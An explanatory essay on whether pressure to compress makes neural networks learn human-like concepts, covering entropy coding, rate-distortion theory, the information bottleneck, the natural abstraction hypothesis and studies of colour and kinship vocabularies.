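# Does pressure to compress make learned concepts match human concepts?

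## What the question asks, and what would count as a match

A concept, as the term is used here, is an internal variable or category that a person or a machine-learning model uses to group cases and predict further facts about them. Someone who recognises an apple can expect seeds inside it, and brown flesh an hour after the first bite, without having seen that apple before. People share many such concepts. Whether neural networks come to share them too is an open question in machine learning and cognitive science. One popular argument for expecting them to is based on compression. The world is too detailed for any finite system to record whole, so a system that must predict it has to summarise it. There are few good summaries, so different systems under the same pressure may well end up with the same ones.

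A short description of an object can be enough to predict what people usually want to know about it. Jan Kulveit (2026), in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, estimates that an atomically precise description of an apple has about 10^25 degrees of freedom, meaning separate quantities that one would have to specify. But position and momentum are enough to work out where a thrown apple will land, mass determines the reading on the kitchen scales, and ripeness is a good predictor of taste and shelf life. The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes the same point about a water bottle in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). The bottle contains roughly a mole of particles (about 6 × 10^23), but six numbers specify its position and orientation, and a few more account for the lid.

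Which small summary of a thing is useful depends on what someone needs to predict. A physicist who throws an apple needs to know its momentum but not its ripeness, while a greengrocer has little use for momentum. Two minds will arrive at the same concepts only if they need to predict much the same things, or if the same few variables are enough to predict nearly everything.

A person's or model's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to describe the world. Some of those concepts stand for things that nobody observes directly, which statisticians call latent variables. For example, a shopper sees a fruit's colour, feels its softness and smells its skin, and explains all three by its ripeness. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) gives as examples the average energy of a gas and the general properties of dogs, which people learn from many dogs and apply to the next one they meet.

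Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main views: concepts are mental representations, abilities (such as telling cats from non-cats and drawing inferences about cats), or abstract objects, roughly the meanings of words. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke argued that a single concept can have different mental representations in different people. Similarly, a neural network represents an input as a vector, a long list of numbers, and two networks could sort apples identically even if their vectors had nothing visibly in common. Researchers therefore compare patterns of similarity, as EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) explains. They check whether both networks place "apple" nearer to "pear" than to "toaster", and repeat such comparisons across many concepts.

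### Three things called compression

In arguments about compression and concepts, people often conflate exact coding, lossy summary and a preference for simple hypotheses. These are related, but evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about another.

Exact coding is the easiest to pin down. Suppose that a packing line delivers apples of four varieties in random order, and a clerk wants to log the sequence in binary digits. Fixed two-digit labels would cost 2 bits an apple. The clerk can save by giving the common varieties shorter labels:

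| Variety | Share of apples | Label | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granny Smith | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Gala | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| Fuji | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| Braeburn | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

No label forms the beginning of another, so a reader can cut the stream of digits back into apples without separators. The average cost is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits an apple, and no cleverer code will beat it, because 1.75 bits is the entropy of the variety. Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome before one sees it, measured in bits:

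$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that this quantity is a floor under the average length of any exact code.

Each label in the table has length $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the variety's probability. A model can replace the clerk by assigning a probability to each variety before every apple arrives. The usual training loss for an apple is $-\log_2$ of the probability the model gave to the variety that arrived, which is also the length of that variety's label in an ideal code built on the model's probabilities. A model that gives every variety ¼ averages 2 bits an apple. A model with the shares backwards (⅛ for Granny Smith and Gala, ¼ for Fuji, ½ for Braeburn) averages 2.625. Training that moves either model towards the true shares brings the loss down towards 1.75 and shortens the log by the same amount.

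A language model does this with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its probabilities depend on everything earlier in the text. The cost of a text is the sum

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1}).$$

Arithmetic coding turns the whole text into one binary fraction of very nearly that length, which avoids rounding up at every token. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) therefore describes ordinary language-model training as a maximum-compression objective. Concepts help a model compress text. A model with some grasp of apples, for example, can save bits by putting higher probability on "orchard" or "bruised" in the right places. Kulveit gives an example from arithmetic, where a learner that knows 3 + 2 = 5 does not need separate facts for oranges, sheep and coins.

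The equivalence is looser in the other direction, from codes to predictors. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, proved that a predictor whose expected loss on a complete text is within δ bits of the entropy yields a code within δ + 2 bits of it. The 2 extra bits apply to the whole text, so they hardly matter for anything longer than a sentence. But they proved the converse, that a code yields an equally good predictor, only for monotone compressors, which keep their outputs in the same alphabetical order as their inputs. Without that condition, the converse fails if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert) exist, as most cryptographers believe they do. In that case, there are data on which an efficient compressor reaches the entropy exactly, but every efficient predictor's loss exceeds it by an amount that grows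 in proportion to the length of the data.

A short code does not guarantee a good step-by-step predictor, which is what language-model training selects for. Suppose each document contains a scrambled message that cannot be unscrambled, followed by the original message. A compressor that sees the whole document can store only the original and recompute the scrambled version from it. A predictor that works from left to right sees the scrambled version first, cannot recover the original from it, and so has to encode both.

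An exact code throws nothing away, and for that reason it does not by itself put two different apples into one category. Lossy compression does. Suppose the clerk stops logging varieties and writes down only the colour, green for Granny Smith and red for the rest. The log shrinks to 1 bit an apple, and the difference between a Gala and a Fuji is gone for good. How much does colour still reveal about variety? The answer is the mutual information between them, the average drop in uncertainty about one variable on learning the other:

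$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Half the time the apple is green, which leaves no doubt about its variety. The other half it is red, which leaves 1.5 bits of doubt, so the average doubt remaining is 0.75 bits. Colour therefore carries 1.75 − 0.75 = 1 bit about variety.

Whether that is a good trade-off depends on what the log is for. A cider maker may not care, but a shop that prices the red varieties differently will. Rate-distortion theory is the mathematics of such trade-offs, and it can't recommend categories until someone specifies how bad each error is. The hopeful view is that physics often determines which errors matter. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, points out that a gear is made of a vast number of moving atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to its angle of rotation. In an idealised gas, chaos wipes out every detail of the particles'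 motion except the conserved quantities: the total energy, the number of particles and the volume of the box. A distant observer could learn only those three quantities, whatever the observer cared about. Apples are a harder case, because much more than a few conserved quantities reaches the people around them.

The preference for simple hypotheses has its standard formal statement in the minimum description length principle. Peter Grünwald (2004), in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, gives a two-part version: choose the hypothesis $H$ that minimises

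$$L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits it takes to write the hypothesis down and $L(D \mid H)$ the number it takes to write down the data with the hypothesis's help. (The letter $H$ has nothing to do with entropy here.) Suppose someone measures the diameter and weight of twenty apples on slightly unreliable scales. A polynomial with twenty coefficients can pass through every point, leaving no errors to record, but the coefficients themselves cost a lot of bits. A straight line is cheap to state and leaves bigger errors. The shortest total usually belongs to some gentle curve in between. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008), a survey of the field, treats the rule as a mathematical form of Occam's razor and notes that it protects against overfitting, the mistake of fitting a theory to random noise.

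The loss that a language model minimises is only the second term of that sum. It counts the bits needed to encode the text given the model, but not the bits needed to describe the model. If trained networks favour simple hypotheses, the preference must come from the architecture, the training procedure or a limit on size. $L(H)$ also depends on the language used to write $H$. A hypothesis that is short in the terms natural to a brain might be long in the terms natural to a network, so both could follow Occam's razor and still choose different hypotheses.

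### Three grades of match

Suppose a person and a network each have something we would call a concept of apple. Let $f(x)$ be how apple-like the person finds a picture $x$, and $g(x)$ the network's score for it. How closely $f$ and $g$ agree can vary widely.

The least demanding grade is a boundary match. It means that, on ordinary pictures, the network's score for "apple" passes its threshold exactly when the person would use the word. Tests on labelled photographs measure this.

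An order match also requires that, among the apples, $g(x) > g(y)$ whenever $f(x) > f(y)$. A person might rank a glossy apple on a branch above a shrivelled crab apple, and the crab apple above a half-eaten core. A network could label all three correctly but rank them by something else, such as how much of the frame they fill, and checking the labels would not reveal this.

The most demanding grade is a match under search, which requires the person to agree that the picture $x^*$ with the highest possible value of $g$ is an excellent apple. An order match would guarantee this if it held for every possible picture, but tests cover only a sample, made up mostly of ordinary pictures. Suppose $g(x) = f(x) + e(x)$, where the error $e$ is zero on every photograph ever taken and enormous on certain patterns of coloured speckle. Then $g$ will match $f$ perfectly in every test on photographs, but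 a search for the highest score will lead to the speckle.

Standard image classifiers have errors of roughly this kind. Kulveit recounts that they agree with people on natural images, but an alteration that people barely notice can make a network label a picture of an apple "toaster" with high confidence. Errors also appear without an adversary. Optimising a picture to maximise the network's "apple" score leads to images that no person would call an apple. A boundary match is still enough for sorting holiday photographs. But we can't infer a match at a harder grade from a match at an easier one, and people who claim that "models learn human concepts" rarely say which grade they mean.

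### Models matching models, and models matching people

"Convergence" can mean that networks come to resemble one another or that they come to resemble people. Agreement among networks is the weaker result, because they might all converge on some statistic of surface texture that no human perceives. If two networks both match people closely, though, they can't be very far from each other.

The natural abstraction hypothesis claims that the world has compact summaries which many kinds of mind will learn, and that human concepts largely match those summaries. Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a separate experiment for each part. To test whether different minds learn the same summaries, one would train predictors in a simulated environment whose abstractions the experimenter already knows, and look for those abstractions inside the predictors. To test whether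 the summaries match human concepts, one would simulate something realistic in low-level detail, compute which information remains relevant at a distance, and check whether a person recognises the result.

Existing measurements also divide into those that compare networks with each other and those that compare networks with people. Researchers at MIT compared networks with each other and suggested that representations grow more alike as models become more capable. A group at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, has since revisited that work and found a more complicated pattern. *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 630 models, 36 of them language models and the rest vision models, with brain scans of four people looking at natural images. Similarity between a network's vectors and a pattern of brain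 activity is evidence about encoding, but only indirect evidence about whether the network and the person would call the same things apples, let alone rank them alike.

In the AXRP interview, Wentworth argues that people, at least, do not treat all possible concepts as equally likely when they learn a word. He considers a baby who learns the word "apple". Counting a one-megabyte image loosely as a million bits, there are about $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ ways to divide all such images into apples and non-apples, and a learner with no prior expectations would need something like $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ labelled examples to find the right one. Babies need only one or two, so they must already have strong expectations about which categories are likely to have names. Wentworth thinks natural abstractions would explain where those expectations come from.

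When a baby learns "apple" from an adult who points at one, pressure to compress might explain why their concepts match, but so might having the same kind of brain and eyes. Neural networks have neither, which makes them an interesting comparison, but most of them learn from data that people made. According to *An Ontology of Representations* (2026), current systems are converging on the statistics of a human-scale world as human instruments and theories have already filtered it. A network that learns "apple" from captions written by English speakers learns a boundary those speakers have already drawn. Its agreement with them is real and may be very useful, but it is poor evidence that a mind with no access to human descriptions would have drawn the same boundary.

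The answer matters for values because people state what they value in concepts too. Wentworth mentions caring about pants, windows and trees, and not so much about fluctuations in quantum fields. Giving a model a goal by pointing at a variable inside it can work only if the model's variables include the things people care about. If a system's model of the world represented human values accurately enough, its builders could aim a fairly simple optimiser at that representation. The Dovetail research wiki's *Convergence of abstractions* describes this step as possibly useful but far from sufficient for safety. The optimiser would search for extreme cases, so the representation would have to match human values in those cases too.

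## How lossy compression forms categories

The clerk's colour log put Galas and Fujis into one category, but that is only one way to group the apples. Ten objects can be sorted into groups in 115,975 ways, and most of them would be useless. We can use rate-distortion theory to find the best ones, given how bad each kind of error is.

### Trading bits for accuracy

Let $X$ be what the code describes, with probability $p(x)$ for each possible value $x$. An encoder replaces $x$ with a label $x'$, which a reader will treat as the original. The choice of label may be partly random, so the encoder is defined by the probabilities $p(x' \mid x)$. The rate is the mutual information $I(X;X')$, the number of bits that the label keeps about the original. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) explains that a code with this rate divides the possible values into about $2^{I(X;X')}$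 groups, so one bit gives about two categories and two bits give about four.

The distortion measure $d(x,x')$ quantifies how bad it is to mistake $x$ for $x'$. Marzen and DeDeo (2015), in *The evolution of lossy compression*, interpret it as how much a confusion harms an organism. Mistaking a tiger for a bush is worse than mistaking a bush for a tiger, so the measure need not be symmetric. Mistaking a tiger for a lion may do almost no harm, because the animal should flee from both. An animal with few bits to encode what it sees does well to put the two cats in one category and the bush in another.

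For any average error $D$ that someone is willing to tolerate, there is a smallest rate that achieves it:

$$R(D) = \min_{p(x' \mid x)\,:\; E[d(X,X')] \le D} I(X;X')$$

Plotted against $D$, this gives a falling curve. Every real code lies on the curve or above it, and one can measure how far above it an actual set of categories lies, such as a language's colour words. To trace the curve, one minimises

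$$I(X;X') + \lambda\, E[d(X,X')]$$

for different values of $\lambda$, the number of bits it is worth spending to avoid one unit of error. At $\lambda = 0$ errors are free, and the best code has one label for everything. As $\lambda$ rises, it becomes worth paying for more distinctions. The optimal encoder has a simple form:

$$p(x' \mid x) \propto p(x')\, 2^{-\lambda d(x,x')}$$

An item tends to get a label that is already common, and its chance of getting a particular label falls exponentially with the size of the error that label would cause.

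### Four fruits and one bit

Suppose four kinds of fruit grow in a wood in equal numbers: large edible, small edible, large inedible and small inedible. A forager can record only one bit about each fruit, by chalking it or leaving it unmarked, and will later have to rely on the marks alone. The penalty is 1 for getting the size wrong and 3 for getting the edibility wrong.

If the mark shows edibility, the forager always gets edibility right but has to guess the size, and is wrong half the time. The average penalty is ½ × 1 = 0.5 per fruit. If the mark shows size, the forager has to guess edibility instead, and the average penalty is ½ × 3 = 1.5. Now suppose the penalties are reversed for a packer, who has to fit the fruit into crates and won't eat it, so that a mistake about size counts 3 and a mistake about edibility counts 1. The table covers every way of dividing the four kinds of fruit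 into two groups, assuming the best possible guess within each group.

| Grouping | Cost to the forager | Cost to the packer |
|---|---|---|
| Edible / inedible | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Large / small | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Large edible with small inedible / the other two | 2 | 2 |
| Any one kind alone / the other three | 1 | 1 |

The forager and the packer have the same wood and the same one-bit limit, but the forager should sort by edibility and the packer by size. Compression alone therefore does not determine the concepts. Comparing how well the two people compress would not reveal the difference either, because swapping the error penalties leaves the whole rate-distortion curve unchanged. They can be equally efficient at every bit limit and still use different categories.

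The budget matters as well. Putting all four kinds under one label uses no bits and costs the forager 2 per fruit on average, while telling all four apart uses two bits and costs nothing. If each kind has to go wholly into one category, then the forager should make no distinctions while $\lambda$ is below ⅔, sort by edibility while it is between ⅔ and 2, and keep all four kinds apart above that. (A forager who encodes long batches of fruit together can do better than 0.5 at one bit per fruit. The theoretical optimum is about 0.34, which involves getting edibility right about 97% of the time and size about 76%. For the packer those percentages trade places.)

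People and neural networks both seem to adjust their perception in this way to how much different errors matter. In *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes* (Schaffner, Bao and colleagues, 2023), people judged which of two striped patches was closer to diagonal. In one condition they earned a fixed sum for each right answer, and in the other the payment rose with how diagonal the chosen patch was. The patches came from the same distribution in both conditions, mostly close to horizontal or vertical, as edges in natural scenes are. Participants' judgement of diagonal patches, relative to other patches, improved more when payment depended on the angle than when it was fixed. In a second experiment, the shift appeared only at the places on the screen where people had trained, which suggests that it happens early in visual processing.

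Schaffner and colleagues then trained artificial networks with a limited-capacity encoder on the same task, and the encoders shifted precision towards the diagonals too. When the researchers froze an encoder trained under fixed payment and retrained only the later layers for variable payment, the network could not recover the lost reward, however complex those layers were. Payment was not the only influence on precision, since people and networks in both conditions stayed more precise about the common angles than about the rare ones. The experiment concerns precision along a continuous scale, not category boundaries.

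Marzen and DeDeo found that a richer environment often doesn't force every organism to form finer categories, and so doesn't erase such differences. They assigned random penalties for confusing the $N$ states of an environment with one another and let $N$ grow. As long as the organism tolerates an average penalty larger than the smallest one, the number of bits it needs levels off, because the number of harmless confusions grows as fast as the number of states. With exponentially distributed penalties and a tolerance of 1% of the penalty for random guessing, 6.6 bits are enough for any number of states. If the organism tries to keep its average penalty below the smallest one, the number of bits keeps growing with $\log N$. Marzen and DeDeo predict that evolution will leave organisms near the boundary between these two cases, so that a predator distinguishes toxic prey from harmless prey but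 not one toxic species from another. This prediction comes from a model with made-up penalties, but the levelling-off should hold more generally, because an organism needs no bits for details it can ignore without penalty, however many there are.

### The information bottleneck

It is easy to invent costs for four fruits, but much harder for a real signal. How bad is it to lose a particular wobble in a recording of someone's voice? Tishby and colleagues pointed out that the distortion measure settles in advance which features of the signal will survive, so that an arbitrary measure amounts to "arbitrary feature selection". They proposed to do without one. Instead of costs, one names a second variable $Y$, the relevance variable, and keeps whatever in $X$ is informative about it. If $Z$ is the category that the code assigns to $X$, the objective is

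$$\min_{p(z \mid x)} \; I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

Here $\beta$ is the number of bits about $X$ that one is willing to store for each bit about $Y$. This is the information bottleneck, and its solution looks much like the earlier one:

$$p(z \mid x) \propto p(z)\, 2^{-\beta D_{KL}[\,p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid z)\,]}$$

The distortion measure is now the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_y p(y)\log_2 \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, which is the average number of bits wasted per outcome by using a code designed for probabilities $q$ when the true ones are $p$. For the clerk who gave all four apple varieties two-digit labels, the divergence is the 0.25 bits wasted per apple. This measure follows from the minimisation and doesn't have to be chosen separately.

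An item joins a category to the extent that the two give similar predictions about $Y$. Suppose $Y$ is whether the eater stays well, and there are two equally large categories. Fruits in category A leave the eater well 90% of the time, and fruits in category B only 10% of the time. A new fruit leaves the eater well 80% of the time. Its divergence is 0.06 bits from A and 1.97 bits from B, so at $\beta = 2$ it goes into A with a probability of 93%. At higher values of $\beta$, the assignment becomes practically certain. Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, showed that penalizing the entropy of the labels, $H(Z)$, instead of $I(X;Z)$ makes membership all-or-nothing at every $\beta$.

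Appearance plays no part in this calculation. Items that yield identical predictions about $Y$ stay in the same category however large $\beta$ becomes, so a red berry and a brown mushroom with the same effects belong together.

The formula is circular, since a category's prediction is the average of its members' predictions and membership depends on the category's prediction. One solves it by starting with a guess, computing the averages, reassigning the items and repeating. Tishby and colleagues proved that this procedure converges, but not that it always converges to the same answer.

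### How categories split

When $\beta$ is 1 or less, the best code has only one category, because a label can't contain more information about $Y$ than about $X$. It may stay that way for a while above 1. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, worked out where the first useful distinction appears. For two equally common kinds of thing whose outcomes are the reverse of the usual ones with probability $r$, their formula reduces to

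$$\beta_0 = \frac{1}{(1-2r)^2}$$

Suppose that edibility correctly predicts whether the eater stays well in 90% of cases, and size correctly predicts whether the fruit will keep for a week in 75%. Let $Y$ consist of both outcomes. Below $\beta = 1.56$, the four fruits form a single category. At 1.56, it starts to split into edible and inedible fruits, and the split sharpens as $\beta$ rises. At 4, each of those categories splits again by size. If size were the more reliable predictor, the fruits would split by size first.

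Real networks show the same kind of threshold. Wu and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones after flipping 20% of the labels. The formula gives a threshold of 2.78, but the networks learned nothing until $\beta$ reached 3.25. In a related comparison, networks with 128 units per layer started learning at a higher $\beta$ than networks with 512. The threshold therefore rises when a distinction is too hard for a small network, just as it does when the labels are unreliable.

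Successive splits can produce a recognisable hierarchy. *Distributional Clustering of English Words* (Pereira, Tishby and Lee, 1993) took 64 nouns that newspapers had used as objects of the verb "fire" and grouped them, without a dictionary, by the other verbs that took them as objects. The first split separated weapons from employees. The next divided the weapons, less cleanly, into projectiles and guns.

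Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, showed that each further split picks out the strongest correlation between $X$ and $Y$ that the existing categories miss. With four kinds of handwritten digit and deliberately noisy labels, their method found three transitions. The networks learned the digits in order from least to most noisy, although one appeared earlier than predicted. For CIFAR10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the method predicted nine transitions, the number of splits needed to get from one category to ten. The prediction matched many of the visible jumps in the networks' performance but seems to have missed some of the later ones.

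### The choice comes back

The bottleneck replaces a table of penalties for errors with one variable, $Y$, but someone still has to choose $Y$, as Tishby and colleagues acknowledge. When compressing a speech recording, the code keeps the words and can discard the voice if $Y$ is the transcript, but it keeps the voice and can discard many of the words if $Y$ is the speaker's identity. The forager's $Y$ is whether the eater falls ill and the packer's is whether the fruit fits the crate, so their categories differ exactly as before.

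Letting $Y$ include everything does not remove the need to choose which distinctions matter. Suppose $Y$ records both the eater's health and the fit in the crate, with no exceptions to either. Then each of the three even groupings in the table carries exactly one bit about $Y$, including the absurd one that puts large edible fruit with small inedible fruit. The objective rates all three the same because it counts bits regardless of what they are about, so a bit about poison counts no more than a bit about crates. Unequal reliability can break the tie, as it did in the example with exceptions, but the most reliable distinctions may not be the ones that matter most to anyone.

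Still, a category can be useful for more than one purpose. In *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck*, Tan, Tegmark and Chuang (2022) compressed the 26 letters and the space, with the next character in Wikipedia's text as the relevance variable. The best division into two groups put the vowels and the space in one group and most of the consonants in the other. People distinguish vowels by how they are pronounced, but the program had no access to sound. The result is encouraging, although English spelling records how people speak, so pronunciation and the next character are not independent.

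### What two compressors must share

Two compressors are likely to form the same categories if they share the same source statistics, bit budget, and relevance variable or penalties for errors. The physical world supplies some of these much more fully than others.

The world supplies most of the source statistics, meaning how often things occur and what follows from them. For example, the fruits that grow in a wood don't depend on which animal is hungry. But a creature's habitat and senses determine which part of the world it samples, and a smaller sample supports fewer categories. When Pereira and colleagues clustered a thousand nouns using about 757,000 verb–object pairs, predictions on new data improved up to 206 clusters and then got worse.

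The number of bits available for a code depends mostly on the creature, although physics determines the resources those bits require. *The physical language of molecular codes* (2010) models a simple biological code that appears only when the benefit of accuracy is high enough relative to the resources coding requires, and suggests that this ratio rises with the richness of the environment and the complexity of the organism. Saving energy can also change how a code works with little effect on its accuracy. Koren and Panzeri (2026), in *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, optimised simulated networks of neurons either for accuracy alone or for accuracy and low energy use. Both kinds tracked a signal about equally well, but they differed in their internal levels of noise and inhibition.

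Which categories form also depends on which resource is limited. Tan and colleagues found that the letter "q", which is rare and nearly always comes before "u", is worth giving its own category when the limit is on the entropy of the labels, because a rare label adds little entropy. When the limit is on the number of categories, "q" is too rare to justify using one.

Relevance depends mainly on the learner's needs. The world determines what a berry does to a given stomach, but birds thrive on berries that poison people, so even "edible" describes a relation between a fruit and an eater. Learners can form the same categories without weighing errors identically. Anyone who minds errors about edibility more than errors about size, whether three times as much or thirty, will sort the fruit by edibility. If the two errors are equally bad, sorting by edibility and sorting by size are both optimal,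 and two otherwise identical people may choose differently. Two learners may also choose differently if different categories are simple for them to state, which neither objective takes into account.

The future is the best candidate for a relevance variable that every creature shares. In *Efficient representation as a design principle for neural coding and computation* (2007), Bialek, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Tishby argue that an action always takes effect after the perception that guided it, so only information that predicts what comes next is useful. As a record of the past gets longer, its entropy grows in proportion to its length, but the information it holds about the future grows more slowly, so the useful share shrinks towards zero. *Predictive information in a sensory population* (2013) reports evidence that the retina encodes this predictive information efficiently, perhaps almost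 optimally.

Bialek and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that organisms which get the most benefit from their resources will also optimally predict their future sensory input. That input depends on what a particular creature can detect and where it goes. Still, prediction gives all creatures in one environment a common reason to discard most of the same detail. A creature that lacks the resources to keep all the remaining predictive bits has to choose among them according to its needs.

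## Are human categories efficient codes?

Colour words are a clear case of a code with too few bits to identify every colour. People can tell apart far more colours than they have words for, so naming a colour always loses information, and languages differ in how they group colours. We can therefore compare real vocabularies, which nobody designed, with the best possible ones.

### Colour words in 110 languages

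The World Color Survey collected colour names from speakers of 110 unwritten languages in non-industrial societies. An average of 24 people per language named 330 coloured chips, one at a time (*Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns*). Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) used the answers to calculate how often speakers of each language apply each word to each chip, then asked how efficient those words are as a code (*Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*).

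Their model has a speaker and a listener. The speaker has a colour chip in mind, say a greenish blue. Because perception is slightly uncertain, the model represents her meaning as a probability distribution centred on that chip and spread over the chips that look most like it. Similarity is measured by distance in CIELAB, a three-dimensional map of colours in which distance approximates how different two colours look to people. The speaker says one word. An ideal listener, who knows how she uses her words, responds with his own distribution, which is the average of all the distributions the word could have stood for.

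The objective is again the information bottleneck. The speaker's meaning $M$ is compressed into a word $W$, which serves as the category, and the colour $U$ is the relevance variable. The complexity of a vocabulary is $I(M;W)$ and its accuracy is $I(W;U)$. Raising accuracy is equivalent to lowering the average divergence between the speaker's distribution over colours and the listener's. A language with one word for all colours has a complexity of zero, while one with a separate word for each of 330 equally common chips would have a complexity of 8.4 bits. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023) reports complexities between 0.84 and 2.65 bits for the surveyed languages, about what two to six equally common words with sharp boundaries would carry.

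The model also requires an estimate of how often people talk about each colour. No one has recorded this for 110 languages, so Zaslavsky and colleagues inferred a "need distribution" from the naming data and averaged it over languages. To check that they had not just fitted it to the languages they were testing, they estimated it from four-fifths of the languages and tested the model on the rest. The held-out languages conveyed on average 0.18 bits less than the best possible vocabulary of the same complexity. When they measured complexity by the number of common colour words instead, the average shortfall was 0.70 bits.

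A language can be efficient at any level of complexity, and the model sets that level with one parameter, the bottleneck's $\beta$. For each language, the researchers found the $\beta$ at which it came closest to optimal and compared it with the ideal vocabulary for that $\beta$. On a scale where lower scores mean more similar vocabularies, the average was 0.18, compared with 0.47 for the word-counting model. Small changes in $\beta$ therefore account for much of the difference between languages. *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) reports that the $\beta$ values are all low, between 1 and 1.14, so no language adds more than 1.14 bits of complexity to its vocabulary to gain one more bit about colour. An independent reimplementation, *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, also found the languages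 clustered at the simple end of the curve.

The ideal vocabularies resemble real ones in other ways too. Their categories split as $\beta$ rises, much as the forager's fruits did, which fits Brent Berlin and Paul Kay's 1969 theory that languages add colour terms in a constrained order. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues reported in *Information-theoretic efficiency and semantic variation* (2018) that the ideal vocabularies also have soft boundaries and often leave large regions without a consistent name. The clearest exceptions are three-word languages, whose categories differ from the ideal ones.

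### Moving the boundaries

A language's nearness to the limit would mean little if almost any vocabulary came equally near. One check is to rotate the language's whole map of colour words along the hue axis, so that the word for red covers oranges, for example, and the word for yellow covers greens. This keeps the number of words and the general layout the same. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, compared every surveyed language with 39 rotated versions and found that 93% of the languages were more efficient than all 39 of theirs.

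They also tested a rival idea, the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's proposal that natural concepts are convex, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. Colour categories are mostly convex, but so are their rotated versions, and only 13% of languages were more convex than all their rotated versions. Convex categories can also be inefficient. Imel and Zaslavsky generated 971,525 perfectly convex colour vocabularies, using searches that deliberately favoured low accuracy, and many were far from the efficiency limit. An efficient category need not be convex either. If a walker only needs to know whether to turn, "left or right" is a useful category even though "straight ahead" lies between its members.

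*When Efficient Communication Explains Convexity* (Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2026) avoids rotations. Rotating a vocabulary by sliding it along the hue axis of the chart distorts its categories in CIELAB, and the rotated system may score badly for that reason. This is a fair worry, but the distortion can't be severe if the rotated categories are still highly convex.

A more serious problem is that very different vocabularies can also be efficient. Carlsson and colleagues generated 800 artificial vocabularies by picking three to ten random colours as prototypes and assigning other colours to them by distance in CIELAB, with soft boundaries. All were close to the efficiency limit, and they tended to be more efficient than the human languages. Yet 38% were markedly unlike every language in the survey. Compact categories of reasonable size seem to be enough for high efficiency, wherever they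 lie. Human boundaries are more efficient than shifted copies of themselves, but they are not the only efficient ones.

### Kin, animals and pronouns

The same approach has also succeeded outside colour. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) lists near-optimal results for the names of containers and animals, for personal pronouns, and for grammatical markers of number, tense and evidentiality (how the speaker knows something). The pronoun analysis compared ten common systems with 1,500 hypothetical ones. The common systems were near-optimal in a model with an egocentric bias, an extra assumption about what people find salient.

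Charles Kemp and Terry Regier reported in 2012 that languages' kinship systems lie near the best trade-off between informativeness and simplicity. They measured a system's complexity as the smallest number of logical rules needed to define its terms from primitives such as "parent", "older" and "female". They used word counts in texts to estimate how often people need to mention each relative, and assumed that these frequencies were the same for every language. Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2025), in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, instead estimated the frequencies separately for English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese by counting phrases such as "my mother" in texts. They also measured complexity in bits.

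Their reassessment exposes a weakness in the measure. A speaker who says "my aunt" is not slightly unsure which relative she has in mind, so they removed the clouds of uncertainty from the model. They then proved that

$$L = H(U) - C + E\big[D_{KL}(\tilde q_s \,\|\, q_l)\big]$$

Here $L$ is the information lost in communication, $H(U)$ is the entropy of the need distribution and $C$ is the complexity of the vocabulary. The last term is the penalty when the listener's interpretation $q_l$ differs from the ideal one, $\tilde q_s$. With an ideal listener the penalty is zero, so every possible vocabulary lies exactly on the limit. All four languages were on the limit, but a language that used the same word for mothers and nephews would be too.

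A count of bits can favour sensible categories only if the model specifies which things are alike, as the apple clerk's log shows. Variety has 1.75 bits of entropy, of which the colour log kept 1 and lost 0.75. If the clerk instead grouped Granny Smiths with Braeburns and Galas with Fujis, the log would keep about 0.95 bits and lose 0.80. The total is 1.75 either way, so neither log is less efficient than the other. In the colour model, CIELAB specifies which colours are alike, so confusing two blues counts as a smaller error than confusing blue with orange. In Kemp and Regier's model, the logical primitives play this role, so the evidence that kin terms are efficient is only as good as the choice of primitives.

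### How people and networks arrive at efficient codes

Speakers don't calculate mutual information, so something else must push vocabularies towards the limit. One possibility is that individual perception already works like an efficient code, as Chris Sims argued in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception* (2018). Under this law, which the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed, people's tendency to treat a new stimulus like a familiar one falls off exponentially with the psychological distance between them. The optimal encoder in rate-distortion theory has the same exponential form, with the severity of an error in place of distance. Sims therefore argued that the law is a consequence of limited capacity. His argument explains how generalisation falls off with distance, but not why two particular stimuli are close together for people in the first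 place.

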